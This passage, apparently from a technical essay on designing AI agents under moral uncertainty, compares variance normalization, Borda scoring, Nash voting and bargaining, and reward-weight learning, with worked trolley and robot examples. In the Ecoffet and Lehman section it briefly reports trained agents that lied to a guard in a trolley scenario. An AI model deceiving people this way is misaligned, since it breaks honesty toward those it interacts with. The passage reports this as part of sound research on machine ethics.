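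*Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, tentatively favors the narrow version. Its main practical reason is that nobody knows where an option stands among all conceivable options, but an agent can roughly survey the ones available to it. The book also treats variance normalization as a way to decide between incomparable theories, so it accepts an exchange rate that differs from one decision to the next.

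Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a further problem for narrow methods. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory the news favours, the agent will then choose between going up, which scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and going down, which scores 4 on both. An agent using a narrow method follows the favoured theory and goes up. But if theory 1 is true, the chance that the news favours it is 0.6, so always going up has an expected score of 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4, while always going down scores 4. The same calculation holds for theory 2, so the agent follows a plan that is worse according to both theories.

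Calculating the spread over both possible decisions solves this case. The theories then have the same scale by symmetry. Going up gains one point on the theory with credence 0.6 and loses three on the theory with credence 0.4, so the agent goes down. Gustafsson replies that options the agent can no longer reach shouldn't affect what it ought to do now. This is a real drawback of the broad version, though it seems less serious than knowingly following a plan that every theory ranks lower.

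### Splitting one option into four

Both versions require a choice of how much weight to give each option. Suppose options A, B and C score 1, 0 and 0 under theory 1, and 0, 1 and 0 under theory 2. The agent has credence 0.51 in theory 1 and 0.49 in theory 2. If the options have equal weights, both theories have a standard deviation of √(1/3 · 2/3) = 0.471, so A wins because theory 1 has the higher credence.

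Suppose that A is a way for a robot to pick up a cup, and that the designer starts recording which of four grips it uses. Each theory gives all four grips the same score, but the list now has six options: four variants of A, plus B and C. Theory 1 scores four of the six at 1, so its standard deviation is still 0.471. Theory 2 scores one of the six at 1, so its standard deviation falls to √(1/6 · 5/6) = 0.373.

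| | A, or each of its variants | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, weight 1/3 each | 0.51/0.471 = 1.08 | 0.49/0.471 = 1.04 | A |
| Six options, weight 1/6 each | 0.51/0.471 = 1.08 | 0.49/0.373 = 1.31 | B |
| Six options, A's variants at 1/12 each | 1.08 | 1.04 | A |

The choice changes from A to B, although the values each theory assigns have not changed. Two variants would have been enough to cause this. Using mean absolute difference or median deviation also changes the choice to B in this example.

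MacAskill and colleagues respond by adding a measure over options, which assigns each option a share of the space of possibilities. When the designer divides an option into variants, the variants' shares must add up to the original share, but they don't have to be equal. In the last row of the table, A's original third is spread over four variants, so both standard deviations return to 0.471 and A wins again.

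The measure also helps with theories that have no best or worst option. Under total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves a world, so the theory's range of values is infinite. Its variance can still be finite if the measure gives extreme options small enough weights.

Range normalization doesn't need a measure to deal with copies, since a copy never changes the highest or lowest score. But adding an option with a new highest or lowest score can change which option wins. If option D, scored at −9 by theory 1 and 0 by theory 2, is added to the original three, the range of theory 1 grows from 1 to 10, which reduces A's total from 0.51 to 0.051. B's total stays at 0.49, so B wins, even though nobody would choose D. This happens however improbable D is. With variance normalization, the effect depends on D's weight: if A, B and C share the rest equally, B wins when D has a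 weight of one in a thousand, but A wins when it has one in ten thousand.

### The doomsday option

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a form of variance normalization on trained agents in 2021. Philosophers had compared options as whole possible worlds, but a learning agent takes many small actions in a row. The method therefore uses Qᵢ(s,a), the total choice-worthiness that theory i predicts if the agent takes action a in state s. With k actions and μᵢ(s) for the mean of the theory's values in that state, the variance is

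σᵢ² = average over visited states of (1/k)·Σₐ (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s))²

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ·(Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε).

The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. The predictions assume that the agent will keep following the compromise between the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a standard learning method, which in effect made each theory's predictions as if that theory would control all later actions. With that method, the agent often lied to a guard to be able to push a man in front of the trolley, and then didn't push him. Both theories rank that outcome below some other available one.

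This method is broad in the sense that it averages over the states the agent visits, and it gives every action in a state equal weight. That weighting caused trouble in a version of the trolley problem with a third option, which triggers a doomsday event:

| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

X is the number of people on the main track. Adding the doomsday option changed many of the agent's decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though the agent never chose doomsday.

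A calculation for a single state shows why, and is simpler than the paper's average over states. Let X be 5 and the credence in utilitarianism 0.6. Without doomsday, the standard deviations are 2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so after scaling, the two theories have equal and opposite gaps between diverting and doing nothing. Diverting scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and doing nothing scores −0.2. With doomsday, the standard deviations rise to 140 and 4.5, which are 70 and 9 times as large, so utilitarianism's gap shrinks much more than deontology's. Diverting now scores 0.67 and doing nothing scores 0.74, so the agent lets the trolley hit five people. It would divert only if its credence in utilitarianism were above about 0.89.

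This too depends on how the options are weighted. Equal weighting gives doomsday a third of the total. If the other two options split the rest equally, the agent would go back to diverting once doomsday's weight fell below about one in 17,000.

A designer could also delete any option that every theory ranks below another. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this stops working if the agent gains a third theory that favours doomsday. Even a tiny credence in that theory would put doomsday back among the options.

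Another method tested, Nash voting, was immune to the doomsday option. It trains a separate sub-agent for each theory and gives each one the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The agent weights these votes by its credence in each theory. Since no sub-agent supports doomsday, none has to spend votes against it.

Nash voting had another flaw. When there was only one decision to make, both sub-agents used all their votes on it, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. With two trolley problems in a row, the sub-agents had a reason to save votes for higher stakes, so the number of people affected the outcome.

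Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the problem, the agent could push a man onto the track, divert the trolley into two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian values of these options were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological values were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting is a reasonable compromise when the credences in the two theories are close. Variance normalization chose it in such cases, but Nash voting almost never did.

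Ecoffet and Lehman showed that Nash voting becomes variance normalization if each sub-agent has to vote in proportion to its theory's real preferences and each vote reduces the sub-agent's voting budget by the square of the vote. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of states.

The experiments illustrate these rules but can't show which would work better in a large system, because each variant was trained only once, in a small grid world. When training didn't stabilize, which happened mostly under Nash voting, the paper reports the results its authors considered most representative.

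### Distinctions that should make no difference

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but judged the methods differently. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, he lists changes to a decision problem that shouldn't affect the combined value function. The options he considers are policies, complete plans for what to do after each possible observation.

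Cloning indifference requires that deleting one of two policies changes nothing if both have the same score on every value function. The other two conditions concern observations that make no difference to any value function, such as whether the light from a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected. Weak irrelevance requires that ruling out one of the two colours changes nothing when they are the only observations possible at that point. Strong irrelevance requires the same when other observations are also possible.

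| Method | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max − mean | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance | No | Yes | No |
| Mean absolute difference | No | No | No |

Median deviation isn't among the methods Armstrong compares, but the splitting example shows that it fails cloning indifference.

An example shows how variance fails the strong condition. A robot is equally likely to be sent to a kitchen or a workshop, where it will choose between two actions. Value function U scores the kitchen actions at 1 and −1 and both workshop actions at 0. V scores the workshop actions at 1 and −1 and both kitchen actions at 0. Over all policies, each function's expected score is either 0.5 or −0.5, so both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

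Suppose that in the kitchen the robot will also see the star, which is equally likely to look red or blue, and that its policy can respond to the colour. Half of the policies take the good action under one colour and the bad action under the other, for an expected score of 0 on U. The standard deviation of U falls to 0.354, while V's stays at 0.5. Normalizing then gives U about 41% more influence than V, because of a colour that neither function depends on. If the robot saw the star in the workshop as well, both standard deviations would fall by the same factor, and U and V would still have equal influence.

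In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls this failure a big worry because it means we can't separate out the irrelevant variables and ignore them. Sharing out weights doesn't automatically fix it, because the policies that respond to colour are new options rather than copies of old ones. But the problem depends on calculating the variance over whole policies. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula averages the variance over states, so the red and blue kitchens would count as two states with half the visits each. Their contributions add up to that of the original kitchen, so U and V keep equal influence.

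Armstrong found no method clearly superior in every way, and was surprised that range, which he considers the crudest, had the best formal properties. Range has these properties, including immunity to copies, because it ignores how many options lie between the extremes. This also causes Sophie's problem, in which range gives a ban on lying so much power over a theory with finer gradations.

### Who chooses the weights

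If an agent uses a measure, someone has to choose it. The agent's current credences about its options are an obvious candidate, but they change as it learns, and the exchange rate between theories would change with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the agent might then choose A while knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen B. They instead propose the agent's fundamental prior, which is the probability it gives to each option before it has any evidence and so never changes.

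Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the prior they once had, and agrees with an earlier critic, Pivato, that the measure is an ad hoc addition. He also distinguishes dividing an option from adding a duplicate. If a designer lists "flip the lever" as "flip it left" and "flip it right", the two share one weight. But if somebody builds a second lever that does the same thing, this adds an option with its own weight, and a narrow method changes the exchange rate. A broad method avoids this because it already counts every possible option. Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure would keep decisions from being implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts. He is criticizing the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many others it beats, but variance normalization needs the same kind of measure.

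Choosing a prior over options is itself a way of choosing a description, which is the deeper difficulty. In the splitting example, a third seemed the correct weight for A because A came first and its variants came later. A designer who started with six options could just as well give each a sixth. Merging the four grips would then give A a weight of two-thirds, and B would win whether the list had three options or six. Dividing weights consistently keeps relabelling from changing the decision, but it doesn't determine the original weights. If B and C have equal weight, the choice in this example switches from A to B once A's weight passes about 0.37.

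The prior also determines how strict Sophie's ban on lying is. If the prior gives lies a total weight of q, the absolutist theory has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). A lie then lowers the theory's value by two standard deviations when q is one half, and by about a hundred when q is one in ten thousand. So the rarer lying is in the prior, the more influence the ban has whenever a lie would help, and variance normalization can have the same problem that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raised against normalizing by range.

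They reply to practical worries that they aim to say which decision is correct, not to provide a procedure that people can follow. But a designer needs a procedure. The measure at least replaces an accident of how outcomes are listed with a number that people can inspect and vary. In the doomsday case, they can ask whether they would defend a weight above one in 17,000. If reasonable priors lead to different choices, normalization hasn't settled which choice is correct, and the designer needs another way to set the exchange rate between the value functions.

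A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving one dollar the same value on every theory. This needs no measure over options, and it keeps extremely improbable outcomes from driving the result. But a theory on which money barely matters would get an enormous scale, so the commenter proposed using a small share of everything one owns instead of a dollar. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two almost identical value functions could get very different weights. The commenter then pointed out a problem with any theory on which each extra dollar spent on its aims matters less than the last. Spending less on that theory makes its next dollar more valuable, so equalizing the value of a dollar shrinks the theory's scale. The agent then spends even less on it, and this continues until the agent spends nothing on that theory.

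## Combining value functions when options can be split or bundled

Every way of setting an exchange rate between value functions required a judgment that needs defending, either about a measure over options or about the worth of a dollar. Two methods need no exchange rate. Borda scoring, from voting theory, uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. Nash bargaining, from economics, also uses how much better each theory rates one option than another, but compares these differences only within a theory. Both methods still depend on how the designer divides the agent's situation into options and decisions.

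### Borda scoring

Some theories have no gaps to measure. On Kant's view, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which step is larger. An average of scores needs an answer to that question. So they treat the theories as voters, weight each vote by the agent's credence, and apply the rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda score on one theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it, minus the number that it ranks above it. The total is

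B(x) = Σᵢ Cᵢ·(number below x on theory i − number above x on theory i)

and the agent takes the option with the highest total. If no theory has ties, counting only the options below gives the same winner with simpler numbers.

Voting theorists often prefer pairwise rules, which elect any candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because gaining credence in a theory can make the choice worse according to that theory. In their example, a commander who has to get aid through enemy territory has four plans and is unsure which of five theories is right. The table gives her credences before and after she hears new arguments for the strictest theory.

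| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Partial consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

One pairwise rule picks the plan whose worst defeat is narrowest. It picks D before the update and B afterwards, although the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. With Borda scoring, the winner changes from A, that theory's last choice, to D, its second choice. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every pairwise rule has cases like the commander's. Rules that award points by position avoid them, and Borda's is the only such rule that also produces a tie whenever credence is evenly divided on every pair of options.

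### Splitting one option in two

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in theory 1, which ranks A above B, and 0.4 in theory 2, which ranks B above A. If each option gets one point for every option ranked below it, weighted by credence, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. The designer then notices two ways of doing B and lists them separately as B1 and B2. Both theories rate B1 slightly above B2, so theory 1 ranks the options A, B1, B2 and theory 2 ranks them B1, B2, A.

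| | Below it on theory 1 (0.6) | Below it on theory 2 (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Now B1 wins, although neither theory has changed its view of A and B. Borda scoring in effect measures the gap between two options by how many other options rank between them. Theory 2 ranks B2 between B1 and A, so its preference for B1 over A counts double, while theory 1 ranks nothing between A and B1.

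Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the rule on related grounds. He argues that a voting rule should be allowed to depend on how strongly people prefer one thing to another, and shows that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies a condition allowing this along with some standard conditions. This is a good argument if the list of options is given, but a designer who writes the list also determines how strong each preference appears. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the rule implausibly sensitive both to minor variants and to options that everyone ranks below another, and B2 is an option of both kinds.

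Adding an exact copy of an option can also change which option scores highest. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can do nothing while a trolley hits five people, flip a switch so that it hits one, or push a large man in front of it. She has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism (which ranks the options, from best to worst, as switch, push, nothing), 0.3 in a simple Kantianism (nothing, then the other two equally) and 0.3 in a sophisticated Kantianism (nothing, switch, push). The switch scores 0.5 on the full formula, and doing nothing scores 0.4. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, each direction still scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6. Theories with 0.6 of her credence rank doing nothing above the switch and theories with 0.4 rank it below, so a second copy of the switch adds 0.2 to the score for doing nothing.

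Their fix uses the same measure over options that variance normalization needs. The agent adds up the measure of the options ranked above and below each option, instead of counting them. If each of Sophie's original options has a third of the measure, the switch wins 0.17 to 0.13. The scores stay the same if the designer lists the switch twice, however its third is divided between the two listings.

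The repair works because every theory is indifferent between left and right. It doesn't fix the example with B1 and B2. If A has half the measure and B1 and B2 have a quarter each, A scores 0.10 and B1 scores 0.15, so B1 still wins. With A's share fixed at a half, A wins only if B1 has more than 0.3 of the measure.

Someone therefore has to decide how large B1 is. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure avoids relying on irrelevant facts, and that doubt applies here. The designer could base B1's share on how many arm movements carry it out, or on how often the opportunity arises, but neither is relevant to whether A is better. B1 and B2 are not exact copies, so it doesn't help MacAskill and colleagues to reply, correctly, that the division among exact copies doesn't matter.

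Nehring proposes deriving the weights from the preferences instead of an outside measure. For instance, each option's weight could be the total credence of the theories that rank it first. B2 then has no weight, and A wins 0.08 to −0.12, just as it would if the designer had never listed B2. The drawback is that the weights change whenever the credences do.

Tarsney's alternative is a pairwise rule called the uncovered set. Roughly, option X covers option Y if X beats Y head-to-head and also beats everything Y beats. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. In the example, A beats both B1 and B2, so only A remains. Adding an exact copy of an option changes nothing, because the copy wins and loses the same contests as the original.

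Tarsney argues that the uncovered set mostly avoids the commander's problem, even though it is a pairwise rule. In the commander's case, it permits plans A, B and D before the update and A, C and D after it. The update raises credence in the strict theory, and that theory's first choice, C, replaces its third choice, B. But the rule still permits three of the four plans, so it gives an AI little help in choosing one.

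A pairwise rule also rarely compromises. If a theory has more than half the credence and a clear favourite, that option wins every pairwise contest, even if every other theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everybody in a tiebreaker, while another loses narrowly to that player and easily beats everyone else. A pairwise rule gives the title to the first player, and Borda's rule gives it to the second. MacAskill and colleagues don't find it obvious which player deserves it.

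Tarsney's other complaint is that Borda scoring implicitly turns rankings into quantities. MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scores represent choice-worthiness and present them only as a way of reaching a decision. This answers the charge that Borda scoring misdescribes the theories, but the choice between A and B1 still depends on the spacing of options in the list.

### Bargaining between theories

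Borda scoring ignores the size of the gaps between options' scores, even when those gaps are meaningful. Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally likely theory scores them at 0, 90 and 100. B is nearly the best under both theories, but all three options get the same total Borda score.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a method that uses the gaps without comparing them across theories. They imagine the theories as parties negotiating over what the agent will do. The disagreement point d lists the score that each theory would get if the talks failed. The agent then takes the option with the highest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, among those that leave no theory below its disagreement score:

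N(x) = (V₁(x) − d₁)^C₁ · (V₂(x) − d₂)^C₂ · …

If d is each theory's lowest score, A and C have a product of 0 and B has √(9·90), or about 28, so B wins. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, and a constant added to them cancels out, so neither changes the result. Dividing a theory into two identical ones makes no difference either, because their exponents add up to the original exponent. Copying an option also makes no difference, as long as the copy doesn't change the disagreement point.

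But no real negotiation takes place, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including each theory's lowest score, a lottery that lets each theory decide with a probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing. One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A grant-maker is unsure whether all sentient animals count or only humans, and has four applications:

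| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal and d is each theory's lowest score among the options. Without the rat research, the lowest scores are 10 and 0. Eradication gains 5 and 9 over them, while cash and leaflets each gain nothing on one theory, so eradication wins. With the rat research, the lowest scores are −50 and 0. Cash now gains 60 and 10, for a product of 600 before taking the square root, and eradication gains 65 and 9, for 585. Adding the rat research makes the grant-maker switch to cash, even though the rat research scores below cash on both theories.

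Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by taking the lowest scores only from the Pareto frontier, the options for which no alternative is better according to one theory without being worse according to another. They point out that variance normalization could use the same restriction, so the restriction isn't a reason to prefer bargaining.

### Two decisions or one

Their main objection to bargaining concerns how much the designer treats as a single decision. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters far more. Each pair below gives the utilitarian score and then the common-sense score.

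| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny takes the decisions separately. The theories disagree about each one, and she may also choose at random. Let q be the probability that she takes the utilitarian option, g the utilitarian gap between the two options and h the common-sense gap. Measured from each theory's lowest score, the product is

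(q·g)^C₁ · ((1 − q)·h)^C₂

which is highest at q = C₁, whatever g and h are. The stakes drop out, and Jenny flips a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the average score is 0 on both theories.

If Jenny treats the decisions as one choice among four options, the lowest score on the Pareto frontier is −10 on each theory. The compromise of letting two die and reducing extinction risk scores 9 on both theories, a gain of 19 on each. The combination that scores highest on one theory gains nothing on the other, so she chooses the compromise. She would not choose it if she considered the decisions separately.

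No agent can treat its whole future as one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore require small-world consistency, which means that a method should give the same kind of answer for a wide range of ways to separate a smaller decision from a larger one. The bargaining method fails this requirement in Jenny's case, even though her two decisions are unrelated. Savage's small worlds raised a similar worry, but about grouping outcomes rather than choices.

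Maximizing expected choice-worthiness passes when every theory treats the issues as separable, meaning that its score for a pair of choices x and y is a sum, aᵢ(x) + bᵢ(y). The expected score is then

Σᵢ Cᵢ·aᵢ(x) + Σᵢ Cᵢ·bᵢ(y)

and Jenny can maximize each part alone. On the scale in the table, letting two die rather than killing one loses 1 utilitarian point and gains 19 common-sense points, for an average gain of 9. The donation to reduce extinction risk also gains 9 on average. She reaches the compromise either way.

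That result depends on Jenny using the same scale for both decisions. If she instead normalizes the theories separately within each decision, the gaps of 1 and 19 become equal and both decisions end in a tie. So the narrow form of variance normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour, has the same defect as bargaining.

Borda scoring can also give different results depending on whether decisions are scored separately or together. If Jenny has a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism and scores the decisions separately, the top-scoring option is to kill the one person. If she scores the four combinations together, the winner is a compromise in which she lets the two die, because it ranks second under both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman saw a related effect in their trained agents, whose votes reflected the stakes only when a second trolley problem was coming.

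### Defending the bargain

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, thinks that bargaining survives this objection. In his version, each theory controls a share of the agent's money and time equal to its credence, and the theories can trade. Someone with 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong, and 60% that it is fine, might order the salad in return for a later concession to the more permissive theory. (An artificial agent that worked this way would need a record of such debts, which is one more thing for its description to include.)

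Plant accepts that the outcome depends on how much is included in a single decision. He imagines a student who puts 40% credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 60% in one that favours fighting poverty. If she considers only her career, she would split it 40 to 60, which would probably make her bad at both jobs. If she considers her career and donations together, she might specialize in one cause and give most of her money to the other. Plant thinks this shows only that planning is complicated, as it is for people with no moral doubts.

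This explains the student's case better than Jenny's. Half a career in a field may be worth less than half as much as a full one, so the student has a practical reason to plan career and donations together. Jenny's decisions don't interact, so if she were certain of either theory, she could make them one at a time without losing anything.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, answer more directly that an agent's options are the plans it is able to decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should choose among all four and take the compromise. The rule doesn't extend to a whole lifetime, because nobody can settle that at once. They leave open what exactly counts as being able to decide.

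A person's psychology determines that ability, whereas a machine's designers can partly set it. An agent that plans one decision at a time would flip Jenny's coins, but the same agent with a longer planning horizon would compromise, even if it had learned nothing about ethics. The rule tells a designer which decisions to combine for a given agent, but it also makes the agent's moral conduct depend on how much computation it can use.

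Kaczmarek and colleagues also change the disagreement point. If bargaining fails, each theory's share of the resources is used as that theory recommends. For decisions that cannot be divided, a lottery picks which theory to follow, and each theory's chance equals its credence. Suppose flooding threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On one theory, all animals count equally. On another, equally likely theory, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

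| | All animals equal | Canary worth a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Fair lottery between the two shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither is better than the lottery on both theories, so the method selects that deal. When no such deal exists, one version of the method runs the lottery and another takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select, because the authors disagree about whether it is acceptable to leave a killing to chance.

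### What to settle before choosing a rule

A designer should decide which choices belong together before comparing rules. To check, the designer can apply a rule to pairs of decisions, first separately and then jointly. If the answers differ, that is a reason to combine decisions the agent can commit to at the same time, especially if different decisions matter under different theories. Combining every decision is impractical, since even ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 joint options.

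The list of variants needs similar care. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney treats an option as a list of non-normative properties but leaves open which properties should distinguish one option from another. For a machine, the outcome description partly settles this, because each feature added to it can split one option into several. The designer can safely merge variants that every theory scores equally in every respect. Removing options that every theory ranks below another would also restore A's win over B1, but this remedy is as fragile here as it was against the doomsday option.

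How the theories are grouped can also affect which option wins. Some theories only rank options while others score them, and Tarsney tentatively favours combining them in stages. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case in which a ranking theory has credence 4/9 and prefers A to B to C. There are also two comparable scoring theories. The first has credence 2/9 and scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, while the second has credence 3/9 and scores them at 0, 10 and 20. Combining the scoring theories first yields a ranking of C, B, A with 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the agent then rejects the first scoring theory, the ranking theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins, even though the rejected theory scored A highest. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to combine all the theories in one step, using Borda scores for those that only rank.

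Which failure is tolerable depends on the agent's work. A household robot makes thousands of small, mostly unrelated choices, and nobody can check how each one was bundled, so it benefits most from a scale that stays fixed across decisions, even if the exchange rate is debatable. Bargaining suits an agent that makes a few large decisions, if its designer can list the joint plans and worries that a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes will dominate those decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat more resistant to this problem, though not immune. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one form of expected choice-worthiness, but in the later version that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they call it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

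## Learning reward weights: how units, priors and near-duplicates change the result

A designer who combines rival theories has to supply an exchange rate between them. When an AI learns from one person, her own answers can show how she trades one feature against another, but a few answers usually fit many different weights. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop, and from that one demonstration a robot could instead conclude that she likes curved paths. The learning method has to pick one of the explanations that fit, and its pick depends on how the designer encoded the features and which items the person compared.

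### Why learners limit the size of the weights

Suppose a person compares two items, and the one she prefers is better by 1 on each of two features. Write Δ = (1, 1) for this difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of her answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂))).

P rises with w₁ + w₂ but never reaches 1. Larger weights always fit her answer better, so no best fit exists.

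Learners therefore limit the weights. Merker and colleagues require the list of weights, taken as a vector, to have a length of at most 1. A common alternative is to add a squared penalty and minimize

−log P + (λ/2)·(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This gives the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. In other words, the learner assumes beforehand that all the weights are of roughly the same size. A weight is an amount of reward per unit of a feature, so this assumption means something different whenever the designer changes a unit.

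### One comparison in two units

At the minimum, λw = (1 − P)·Δ, so the fitted weights are proportional to the recorded differences. In the example they are equal. Now suppose the designer records the first feature in units a tenth as large, as when switching from centimetres to millimetres. The same comparison becomes Δ = (10, 1). With λ = 0.1, the two fits are:

| | Original units | First feature in units a tenth as large |
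|---|---|---|
| Recorded difference | 1 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Fitted weights | 1.06 and 1.06 | 0.52 and 0.052 |
| Weights per original unit | 1.06 and 1.06 | 5.2 and 0.052 |
| Ratio of weights, original units | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Probability of her answer | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Score for gaining 1 of the first and losing 2 of the second | −1.06 | +5.1 |

Both fits are consistent with her answer, but they give different results for the trade in the last row. The factor of ten enters twice because the fit gives ten times the weight to a difference that is numerically ten times as large, and converting that weight back to the original unit multiplies it by ten again. Limiting the length of the weight vector produces the same ratio, because the best vector of a given length also points along Δ.

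The coffee robot measured distance in steps of 25 centimetres. If its designer had used steps of 1 centimetre, one comparison would have raised the relative weight on distance by a factor of 625.

More answers help if they show how the person weighs one feature against the other. If she also refuses the trade, the ratio becomes about 0.27 in the original units and 0.5 in the smaller ones, and both fits now imply refusing it. Repeating the first comparison would not have had this effect, because it gives no information about how she weighs the two features.

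### Removing the effect of units

The usual remedy is to standardize the features, dividing each by its standard deviation over a sample of outcomes. If a change of unit makes a feature's numbers ten times as large, their standard deviation is also ten times as large, so the unit cancels.

The agent's decision now depends on the sample instead of the unit. After one comparison with equal differences, each weight per original unit is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's variance. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 in the sample, the weights are equal and the agent refuses the trade. If the designer collects the sample in a cramped kitchen, where the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 4 times the second feature's and the agent accepts. The decision switches when the first feature's standard deviation is about 0.71.

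Standardizing features assumes that a typical variation in one matters about as much as a typical variation in another. Variance normalization makes the same assumption about theories, and in both cases adding copies of some outcomes to the sample changes the result. As with Sophie's ban on lying, rarity increases influence. After a single comparison, a yes-or-no feature present in one outcome out of 10,000 would get about 10,000 times the weight of a feature with a variance of 1. A feature that never varies in the sample can't be standardized.

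A designer can instead put the prior on trade-offs. For example, she might say that moving 25 centimetres away from the laptop is probably worth between one and a hundred degrees of tilt. When she changes a unit, she converts the prior along with the feature, and the fitted trade-off stays the same. This method needs no sample of outcomes, but it assumes she already knows roughly which trade-offs are plausible for this person, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn. I expect it to work better for trade-offs between distance and tilt than for those between honesty and helpfulness.

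Merker and colleagues take much of the prior from the person's earlier demonstrations. Their method keeps what the robot learned about features she taught well, uses a flat prior for features she neglected, and pulls the weights toward zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The robot then asks about the pairs of paths that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. A flat prior stays flat when a feature's units change, but the limit on the weight vector's length and the strength of the pull toward zero both depend on the units.

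### When one kind of behaviour has many versions

Learning from demonstrations raises another problem, because the robot has to consider what else the person could have done. The usual model, called the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of a path ξ proportional to exp(R(ξ)).

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of one half. If the robot's list also includes two slight variants of the right-hand path, each of the four paths gets a quarter, so the predicted chance of going left falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, n versions with reward R have a combined weight of

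n·exp(R) = exp(R + ln n),

so listing three versions of a behaviour has the same effect as adding 1.1 to its reward.

This also distorts what the robot learns. Suppose it gives equal credence to two hypotheses: the person is indifferent between the sides, or she values going right by one extra point. Its credence in the second hypothesis after watching her once would be:

| | One path on each side | One on the left, three on the right |
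|---|---|---|
| She goes right | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| She goes left | 0.35 | 0.30 |

When there are more paths on the right, the robot treats going right as weaker evidence that she likes that side, and going left as stronger evidence that she doesn't. It therefore learns too little from behaviour with many close alternatives and too much from behaviour with few.

The correction that Bobu and colleagues propose, Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections (LESS), divides each path's weight by the density of similar paths around it:

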